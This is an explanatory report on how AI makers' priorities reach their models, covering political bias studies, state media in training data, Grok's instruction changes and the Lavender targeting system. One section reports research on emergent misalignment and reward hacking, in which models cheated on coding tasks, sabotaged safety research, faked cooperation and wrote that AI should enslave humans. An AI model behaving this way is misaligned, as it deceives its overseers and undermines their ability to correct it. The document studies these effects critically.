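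The experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports, but left open whether the instrument would be binding. Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, a UN transcript shows. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Their proposal failed, according to an Associated Press report in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition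 from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

On 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

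A binding protocol would place duties on states, and each state would have to pass them on to makers and integrators through its own laws and contracts. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, where no single country has a veto. Governments did this for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

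## Whether language models share their makers' outlook

How much a maker is to blame for a wrongful death depends partly on which tendencies its training gave the model. Researchers have mostly looked for such tendencies in models' political opinions, which are easier to score than judgements about targets. Their results apply only indirectly to military use, but they help show how a model acquires an outlook and how hard it is to trace the source.

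### Nineteen models and 3,991 political figures

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models. Six came from the United States, four from China, three from Russia, two from France, and one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The preprint came out in October 2024 and the final version in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026.

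Models often change their answers to direct political questions when the wording changes, so Buyl and colleagues asked indirectly. They told each model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked American surveillance secrets. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model had to pick one of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

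They repeated this for 3,991 politicians, soldiers, activists, writers and other public figures. They asked the questions in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), or as many of them as a model supported. They discarded refusals, descriptions that did not match Wikipedia, and figures whom too few models could describe, which left 257,417 of 307,307 responses.

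The researchers converted the five answers to scores from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had already labelled each figure's political positions from a Wikipedia summary, using 61 labels such as support for or opposition to the European Union. For each model and language, the researchers averaged the scores of all the figures who shared a label. Some models rate nearly everyone highly and some labels belong mostly to admired people, so the comparisons between regions and languages remove both effects. For example, if a model scores supporters of equality 0.04 higher than the average model does, but scores everyone 0.02 higher, its relative preference for supporters of equality is 0.02.

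Western models gave relatively high scores to figures associated with human rights, equality, minority groups and peace. Models from Arabic countries gave these figures relatively low scores, and their scores differed most from those of other regions. Models were also more critical of the West when questioned in Russian. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The figures that the Chinese models rated more favorably were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

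Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models answering in English, Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive values, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those associated with central planning.

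The size of these differences is harder to judge because Buyl and colleagues plot the score differences on charts but give no overall effect size. They report that 54.7 percent of the variation between models and languages lies along a line from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and 11.3 percent along a second line that includes attitudes to China. These figures describe the pattern of the differences, not their size, since tiny differences could produce the same percentages. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told the website PsyPost that the effects may be relatively small in isolation (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). He thinks they could still matter because so many people use the models.

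The regional averages also mix the maker's location with the language of the question. The two models from Arabic countries answered only in Arabic and English, whereas several Western models answered in all six languages, so part of the gap between regions may be due to language. The comparisons among American models in English avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the company matters.

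### What a match between model and maker leaves open

The study's title mentions the creators' ideology, but Buyl and colleagues measured only the models. They didn't survey the companies' staff or study their instructions to raters. De Bie said the models' viewpoints align with "what are commonly perceived to be" their creators' views. A common perception of Google or xAI may be correct, but it doesn't establish what the company's staff believe, let alone what they wanted the model to do.

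The researchers found that Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o were similar to Grok, while Meta's models resembled Gemini. They compared each company's models with the other American ones, so this may mean only that Claude and GPT-4o were less progressive than Gemini and Meta's models. Either way, someone who knew only the companies' reputations could have predicted where Gemini and Grok would fall, but probably not Claude.

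Even a perfect match between Gemini's lean and its maker's outlook would not show that the maker intended it. The lean could also be a side effect of rewarding polite answers, or come from training text that any company would have used. Buyl and colleagues write that they did not try to identify causes because most makers disclose too little about how they build their models.

Teuken, the German model, is a partial exception, because its makers said they wanted it to reflect European values better than models centred on English. In French and Spanish, it was at the progressive end of the range. That fits the stated aim, but Teuken also answered "very negative" unusually often, so its position may partly reflect an odd use of the scale.

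The scores are also uncertain because each model graded its own text. A low score can mean that the model wrote a hostile description or that it rated a fair one as hostile. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues called the scores "moral assessments" in their 2024 preprint and "sentiment" in the journal version. "Sentiment" is more accurate, because a model can describe a general warmly without judging that he acted well.

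All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced most of them, so the ranking of companies is out of date. The question of how an outlook enters a model will stay relevant longer, and other researchers have studied each stage of that process separately.

### Text that governments put on the web

A model can pick up an outlook that its maker doesn't hold. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces Chinese state media coverage from newspapers into training data and then into the answers of American models.

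Researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that Chinese officials had scripted and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the name.

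To test whether state-controlled news changes a model, researchers continued the first stage of training of Llama 2, a Meta model whose weights are public, on different sets of Chinese documents, then asked it about Chinese politics. After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but smaller effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

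This experiment is stronger evidence of causation than a survey because the researchers changed the training text themselves and compared the results. The effect persisted after they gave each version ordinary post-training in English, which supports the view that later training can hide the effects of earlier training without removing them.

The American companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs of state media in the companies' models. When given the first halves of distinctive state-media phrases, the commercial models they tested could complete between 3 and almost 10 percent of them. They also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent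 of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is rarely spoken elsewhere, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language if the country's press was less free. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no one can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. They repeated several of the tests on the newest models available at publication.

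OpenAI and Anthropic presumably did not want to improve the Chinese government's image. If their models do so in Chinese, the outlook came from text that officials wrote for newspaper readers. The companies contributed by training on a large amount of web text without removing the officials' writing, which would have been difficult. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of the copies.

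### Preferences taught in post-training

Makers have more control over post-training, because they choose the raters and write the instructions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, gave an early sign that this stage affects models' politics. It compared models' answers with those of different groups in American opinion polls. According to the summary in *Personality testing of large language models*, the models leaned towards the liberal views of more educated and wealthier people, and the lean was especially strong in models tuned on human feedback.

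That comparison suggests that post-training strengthened the lean, but it doesn't show whether anybody intended that. OpenAI might have hired raters with liberal views, or raters of all views might have preferred answers that sounded tolerant.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a later experiment in which Weeber and colleagues deliberately changed models' preferences by training them on pairs of preferred and rejected political answers. All of the pairs were in English, but the models' answers moved by almost the same amount in German, French, Spanish and Italian. So a maker that uses post-training to instill a political preference in one language can change what users read in others, though the experiment does not show that any company has done so on purpose.

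### Rules that Chinese makers must follow

Chinese makers work under written political rules, so there is better evidence that their models' outlook is intended. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before release, and the internet regulator checks how their models answer sensitive questions.

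Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, running the full set 100 times on each model. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

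Some answers were more misleading than a refusal would have been. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek missed the main facts completely in about 22 percent of its answers, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek about the government's past failings in public health, it suggested focusing on "positive achievements" instead.

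Chinese web text is already heavily censored, which might explain why Chinese models refuse more questions than American ones without any decision by their makers. Pan and Xu tested this by also asking the questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which poor technology or general caution should have affected too.

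The timing also fits regulation as the cause, because ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect. But it also came from a university setting, which could explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Only one of their four Chinese models dates from 2025, and counting refusals does not show whether they came from a model's training or from a filter the company placed around it.

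Still, a company that must pass a political inspection has a reason to make its model avoid certain subjects, so the makers probably intended much of this behaviour, without necessarily agreeing with it. An engineer in Beijing may admire Liu Xiaobo and still train a model not to discuss him. The model's avoidance would then reflect the company's need to comply rather than the engineer's opinion.

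Buyl and colleagues excluded refusals from their scores, so they did not measure the behaviour in which Pan and Xu found the largest differences. A model that refused to discuss any dissident would have looked less partisan than it was.

### Grok's changing instructions

Standing instructions are the easiest route to observe because a company can change them overnight and users notice the difference. Three episodes involving Grok in 2025 show different ways a maker's outlook can reach users through these instructions.

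In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated questions. Musk had often posted on the subject. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Waight and colleagues cite this admission as an example of direct control over a model's output. Whoever made the change intended the effect, but by xAI's account the company did not. xAI reversed the change and began publishing Grok's standing instructions.

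In early July, after xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok posted praise for Adolf Hitler. The company apologised and blamed an update that had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI had wanted a blunter chatbot, but the instructions made Grok behave far worse than the company says it intended. A competent maker would probably have tested the instructions on hateful posts first.

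Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the war in Gaza. This step was not in its published instructions. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it was xAI's product and looked for what the company or Musk had said. If that explanation is right, Musk's opinions reached users directly without anyone having intended it. xAI then changed the instructions to stop the searches.

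These episodes are better evidence of cause than a survey of finished models. In May, the behaviour began after a change to the instructions and ended when xAI reversed it, while the rest of the system presumably stayed much the same. But xAI supplied most of the explanations, and a company accused of pushing its owner's politics has a reason to describe the cause as an accident.

They also show why an inquiry into a military system would have to recover the exact instructions in force at the time of the incident. If an integrator had rewritten them since, testing the model a month later could give a different result.

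### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they intend

Most makers say they do not want their models to take sides. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, to keep its own opinions on divisive subjects to itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that a model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own. If these companies' models lean to one side, they do so against the companies' stated aims.

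The documents do set out other priorities, such as honesty and avoiding serious harm. If a model's behaviour matches one of these, that is better evidence that its maker intended to pass the priority on, because the maker wrote it down and trained the model towards it. The match still isn't proof, since much of the training text praises honesty too. Anthropic also doesn't ask Claude simply to copy the company. The constitution says Claude should refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic, and acknowledges that training may not produce the character the document describes.

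The constitution is a weaker guide for military users because it applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit the document. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security customers, which it said refuse less often when working with classified information. The constitution does not list the specialised models, so the public cannot tell whether Claude Gov is among them or which parts would not apply.

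The Pentagon later objected to Claude's constitution, but neither critics nor defenders of Anthropic can tell from it how a model used in a military headquarters would behave. The company could settle much of this question by publishing the document it uses for national security models, or at least by listing how that document differs from the constitution.

### How the question changes the answer

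If a maker's outlook fully determined a model's politics, the model would lean the same way in every language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested this with the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. They gave it four times in English, Spanish and French to five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, and Mistral Large.

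When the five models were asked the questions in Spanish or French instead of English, four or five of the ten possible pairs changed order, depending on the language and the scale. Shuffling the models at random would reverse five on average. Some of the reversals involved models with nearly equal scores, which makes the result less striking. But a claim that one company's model is to the left of another's may hold only in the language of the test.

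The researchers checked whether poor translation explained the differences between languages. The differences persisted with new translations, paraphrased statements and a second questionnaire, although particular shifts changed in size and, in some cases, direction. The researchers conclude that such a test measures a model's answers in one language on one questionnaire, not a political attribute that the model shows everywhere.

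Weeber and colleagues found more stability across languages. Before their training experiment, they gave six models 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages, and overall differences between the languages were negligible. They had started with 15 models and kept only those that passed checks for consistent answers. Language may therefore matter less when models answer consistently, or when the languages' speakers share much of the same political culture.

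A deeper problem with the questionnaires is that models' answers depend on how they are asked to respond. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models often gave different answers when the researchers stopped forcing them to choose a listed option. The answers also changed with how the researchers forced the choice, and changed again when the models could write freely. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) adds that political tests have their own biases and that few users make a model choose from a fixed list.

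Small differences in wording can change a language model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in 2022 LaMDA, an early Google model, gave divergent answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". LaMDA is now obsolete, but newer questionnaire studies still find that wording matters.

Buyl and colleagues designed their two-step method to avoid these faults, and it is probably closer to normal use than a questionnaire. However, it also depends on how the questions are worded. They tried several versions of the questions on 200 figures and kept the one that produced the fewest unusable answers. That is a sensible way to choose, but they did not repeat the full study with the other versions.

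Models may still have stable tendencies even if their answers vary, just as a person with settled views may speak differently to a pollster and a friend. But a tendency counts as one of a system's values only if it persists across reasonable ways of asking, and many published claims about models' politics are based on a single questionnaire in English.

### Leanings that rival makers share

Language models from rival companies often have similar political leanings. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave political tests to 24 chat models from many different makers, and most came out left of centre. If models simply took on their makers' outlook, one would expect more variety among models from competing American, European and Chinese firms.

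One explanation is that the makers share an outlook, since many of their engineers have similar educations. Another is that they share materials and methods. They train their models on overlapping web text, hire raters through similar contractors, and sometimes train on the output of one another's models. Rozado found that models without post-training scored near the political centre, but their answers were often incoherent, so he could not conclude much from them. A third possibility is that the tests score polite, cautious answers as left-leaning.

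The regional differences in Buyl and colleagues' study do not contradict this. Companies in one country can share a lean while differing from companies elsewhere, and a test of opinions on taxes and abortion may miss a difference over Hong Kong. A shared lean complicates accountability. An armed force could have bought from a competitor and got much the same tendency, so the outlook of the firm it chose probably did not cause it. But that firm may still have failed to test for a problem common across its industry.

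### Tendencies that no maker wanted

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it praised users' bad ideas. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in post-training, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI wanted satisfied users, and training for that produced flattery it did not want. This is the clearest example from commercial models of a maker's priority shaping a model in an unintended way, because OpenAI itself identified both the priority and the training step that introduced it.

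Other unwanted tendencies match nobody's priorities. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. They reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, including recommending dangerous acts and writing that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on questions chosen to bring out the effect.

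The researchers then changed the examples so that the user requested insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, but the harmful answers disappeared. This suggests that the original examples, in which an assistant secretly harmed its users, had taught the model to write like a malicious character in general, not only to write bad code.

Ordinary training can produce harmful behaviour that a model's makers did not intend. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks of the kind the company uses in training. The model also began to sabotage safety research and fake cooperation, which nobody had trained it to do. Most of the sabotage and faked cooperation disappeared when the researchers told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which broke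 the link between cheating and deception.

These results show that a maker's outlook cannot fully explain how its model behaves. A company could employ only careful and humane people, write an excellent constitution, and still produce a model with a dangerous tendency because of a flaw in its coding exercises. Investigators who studied only the company's politics would miss that flaw.

### Which sense of inheritance each result supports

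Intended inheritance, unintended inheritance and mere resemblance each need different evidence. Some of the results above fit none of these categories, because the model absorbed something other than its maker's outlook.

| Result | Sense it best supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Differences by region and company in Buyl and colleagues | Resemblance | They measured neither the makers' views nor the causes |
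| Chinese models' refusals in Pan and Xu | Intended, though not proven | The law demands it, and the gap shrinks on less sensitive subjects |
| Stronger liberal lean after human feedback | Unintended, or resemblance | Post-training appears to add to it, but makers say they want balance |
| Grok's South Africa replies | Intended by whoever changed the instructions | xAI says the change broke its own policy |
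| Grok's searches for Musk's posts | Unintended, on xAI's account | The owner's views reached users without an instruction |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Unintended | OpenAI traced it to the weight it gave to user ratings |
| State media's effect in Waight and colleagues | None of the three | The outlook belongs to a government, not the maker |
| Reversals between languages in Levy Yeyati and colleagues | None of the three | They weaken any claim that a model has one political outlook |
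| Harmful answers after training on insecure code | None of the three | The tendency matched nobody's priorities |

A maker that sells a model to an armed force cannot use the results in the last group as an excuse, because researchers have published them and the maker can now foresee such effects in general terms.

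## How targeting systems carry the priorities of the institutions that build them

Targeting software gives investigators more evidence of its makers' priorities than a language model does, because researchers have to infer a language model's outlook from its answers. The builders of targeting software must decide in advance whom to call a fighter, how to weigh one kind of mistake against another, and how high a score puts someone on the target list. These decisions stay in the software as labels and numbers, which show what harm the institution was prepared to accept.

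### How bias enters a military system

The bias that Blanchard and Bruun trace to society is hard to correct because even accurate data can contain it. If an army has watched one district far more closely than another, its records will show more militants there, and software trained on those records will keep directing attention there. Deleting sensitive details such as ethnicity may not help, since the software can use other patterns in the data that correlate with them.

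Bias in data processing and algorithm development comes from developers' choices, such as how they label the data and measure success. Many of these choices concern proxies. No sensor detects membership of an armed group, so developers look for behaviour that might go with it. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 SIPRI report by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, gives the example of using prepaid phone cards, which is also common among civilians in some communities. Armed men travelling together may be hunting or on their way to a festival. The problem is worst when enemy fighters don't wear uniforms.

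Bias can also arise once a system is in use. Like the classifier trained on desert images, a tool can fail in surroundings that its training data didn't cover. A long war also changes the population. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to 30 percent during a conflict. Software trained on pre-war data would then be used on many more people whose movements were rare in that data. Some systems also learn from their users, so an analyst who readily approves one kind of suspect may get more suggestions of that kind.

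SIPRI counts only unintended unfairness as bias. That leaves out priorities an institution chose on purpose, such as accepting more wrong names to find more fighters. These choices matter at least as much for accountability.

### What the laws of war require

No rule in the laws of war mentions bias, so SIPRI works out what the general rules imply. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Software that misidentifies a hunting party as a patrol can lead an army to break it. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software that fails to detect people can lead a commander to underestimate that harm. For example, a system trained without images of wheelchairs may miss the people who use them.

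The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Constant care is the wider duty to spare civilians throughout military operations, including planning.

A commander can sometimes excuse a disproportionate attack by showing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, so SIPRI's argument is strongest on the duty to take precautions. SIPRI says users breach that duty if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further, even if they do not violate the principle of distinction. It adds that the duty arguably begins at the design stage, so an army that negligently trained its software only on Western media reports might already have breached it. Negligence may be enough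 for a breach, without proof of intent, so carelessness that rarely makes an officer a war criminal could still breach the state's obligations.

Lawyers disagree about how much discretion the laws of war give armed forces in describing their targets. Some say it is wide, but SIPRI argues that it does not cover criteria that are unreasonable and cause foreseeable, systematic errors. The ban on adverse distinction, the rule closest to a ban on discrimination, clearly protects prisoners, but it is unsettled whether it applies to choosing targets.

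More representative data would reduce some of these risks, but Bruun and Bo point out in a shorter article that collecting it may mean watching the local population more closely. Testing would help too, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing it.

### One program, two lists

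Suppose an army scores 1,000,000 people by how closely their phone records and movements resemble those of known fighters. Of these people, 20,000 are actually fighters. The army chooses a cut-off and lists everyone who scores above it.

| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters listed | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Fighters missed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Others wrongly listed | 980 | 9,800 |
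| Share of the list that is wrong | 8.9% | 35% |

The software and the data are the same in both columns. The loose cut-off wrongly lists only 1 percent of the 980,000 people who are not fighters, so a salesman could truthfully claim that it clears 99 percent of them. But more than a third of the people on the list are not fighters, because civilians far outnumber fighters.

Loosening the cut-off adds 8,000 fighters and 8,820 other people to the list, so just over half of the people it adds are not fighters. Let M be the harm from missing a fighter and W the harm from wrongly listing someone else. The loose cut-off prevents 8,000 × M of harm and causes 8,820 × W, so it is the better choice only if M is more than about 1.1 times W. Data cannot supply M or W, so somebody in the army has to decide how many other people it may put at risk to find one more fighter.

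Developers can build the same judgement into the software earlier, through the penalties they set for each kind of error. If the software can estimate the probability p that a person is a fighter, the expected penalty is lowest when the army lists everyone for whom p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, where M is the penalty for missing a fighter and W is the penalty for wrongly listing someone. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the army would list anyone who is more likely than not to be a fighter. If wrongly listing someone is nine times as bad as missing a fighter, it would list only people with a probability above 90 percent. A score of 90 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a 90 percent probability, because a score may rank people correctly without being a probability.

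An analyst may still remove a wrong name from a list before it leads to a wrongful death. A loose cut-off with a thorough review of each name could therefore do less harm than a strict one with no review. An inquiry needs to establish both where the cut-off was and what happened to the names above it.

### How a wider label hides errors

Suppose 6,000 of the 9,800 people wrongly listed under the loose cut-off are police officers and rescue workers. They work for the political movement whose armed wing the army is fighting, but they do not fight. If the army then counts anyone on the movement's payroll as a "fighter", the number of errors falls from 9,800 to 3,800, and the error rate from 35 percent to 14 percent. The list still contains the same 27,800 people, and those who do not fight are in as much danger as before.

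An internal audit might honestly confirm the lower figure, because the auditors would be using the army's definition. An outsider given only the error rate could not tell that the definition had changed. Legally, however, an army cannot turn a rescue worker into a lawful target by renaming a category.

The damage grows if developers train the software on the wider label. The software then gives high scores to other civilians whose phone records resemble a rescue worker's. The list becomes less accurate, and some of the new errors also go uncounted because they fit the wider definition.

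### What unnamed officers said about Lavender

The Israeli army used a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240. Most public knowledge of the system comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Outsiders cannot check most of what they said.

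According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by "Colonel Yoav", who headed the AI centre of Unit 8200, an army intelligence unit. The colonel described a system that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, saying "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people take the final decisions. The lecture is still the best evidence that the army used scores and cut-offs, because it does not depend on the unnamed officers.

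The account of the labels comes from one source, who worked with the military data scientists who trained Lavender. He said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers, in the training data. He objected that this made the software more likely to pick out civilians. If he is right, Lavender had the same fault as in the invented example.

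A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that his superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, and three other sources gave about the same figure. B. also said that when the army broadened its definition of an operative, the software began to flag police and civil defence staff.

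The best-known figure for Lavender is an error rate of 10 percent. According to the sources, it comes from a check that intelligence staff made about two weeks into the war, using a random sample of several hundred names. The army then let officers use Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The figure has bigger problems than sampling error. If the sample had contained 300 names, the true error rate would probably have been between 7 and 14 percent.

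It is less clear what the staff counted as a correct identification. Abraham first writes that they checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and later that the other 10 percent did not belong to its military wing. A civil defence worker could meet the first definition but not the second. An error rate measured at one cut-off is also a poor guide to the rate at a lower one, where more of the names are likely to be wrong. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats a 10 percent margin of error as a feature of Lavender, but the figure applies at most to one definition and one cut-off. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) adds that nobody independent audited it. Multiplying 37,000 by 10 percent therefore does not give a reliable estimate of how many people were wrongly listed.

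B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, mostly listening to the voice to check that the target was a man. This would catch some cases in which a woman was using a suspect's phone, but it could not catch most of Lavender's mistakes, which B. said happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The assumption that men are probably fighters is older than AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite earlier research on armed forces that treated men of a certain age, in certain places, as lawful targets.

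Two sources said the army had also fixed in advance how many civilians it could kill along with each junior suspect. One put the limit at 15 and the other at 20. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm of each attack against its military advantage, and a standing limit for all junior suspects replaces that judgement.

The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but according to the investigation, the army did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. B. had more trust in the software than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a person's choice of targets, which is a reason to have consistent rules, but it does not justify a 20-second review.

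### The army's reply and later findings

The Israeli army (IDF) rejected these claims in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and does not contain a list of people whom the army may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and commanders to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one.

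Much of this reply concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did, so both accounts can be true. The statement gives no figures for how long analysts spent on each name or how many they rejected. The army's denial that it predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the colonel's lecture, unless the army had stopped using the system he described. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

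Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender and three other Israeli tools and warned that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, a Washington Post investigation cited unnamed soldiers who described software that counted active mobile phones to decide whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software approved the strikes if the count suggested that less than a quarter of the population was still there. It made no allowance for children without phones or phones that were switched off. Suppose that 480 of a neighbourhood's 1,000 residents have stayed and half of those are children without phones. The software would count 240 people, or 24 percent, and approve the attack. SIPRI's 2025 report warned that using phones as a proxy for people leaves out those who don't have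 one.

In 2026, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. The training data for this method contains some confirmed militants and many people nobody has classified. Software can learn from this data to rank people by how closely they resemble the militants. But without confirmed civilians to test it on, its builders cannot directly measure how often it wrongly flags a civilian. They have to check a sample by hand, and the result, like the training labels, depends on how they define a militant.

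Rehak also says that the army lowered the cut-off to match the aircraft and ammunition available, and he infers that the targets never had a real basis. This inference goes too far, because some people with lower scores may well have been fighters. But the availability of weapons has no bearing on whether someone is a fighter, so the army should have checked targets more carefully when it lowered the cut-off. Woodcock and Rehak rely partly on Abraham's reporting, so their paper does not independently confirm it.

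A later investigation by Abraham and the Guardian found that a classified army database listed some 8,900 militants as killed by May 2025. Given the total death toll, this meant that at least 83 percent of the Palestinians killed were civilians. Israeli officials had generally claimed that one or two civilians were killed for each militant. The 83 percent figure suggests that civilian deaths depended heavily on how much harm to civilians the army allowed around each target. It is not Lavender's error rate, because a bomb aimed at a correctly identified militant can kill his whole family, and many strikes did not involve Lavender.

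Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Cut-offs help explain how that could happen. Each target is scored and approved separately, so a lawyer who reviews one file may find nothing wrong with it, and no file records the decision to lower the cut-off for all of them.

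### Whom to question when the army is the maker

According to Abraham's sources, the army's own data scientists trained Lavender and its own officers used it. As both maker and operator, the army could not use a company's usual excuse that it had no way of knowing what the customer would do, or a commander's usual excuse that a supplier had kept the training data secret.

The separation was not complete, because outside firms can still provide services to such an army. +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft withdrew cloud services from Unit 8200 in September 2025, after the magazine revealed that the army was storing millions of Palestinians' intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers. But storing recordings does not mean that a company decides who counts as a militant.

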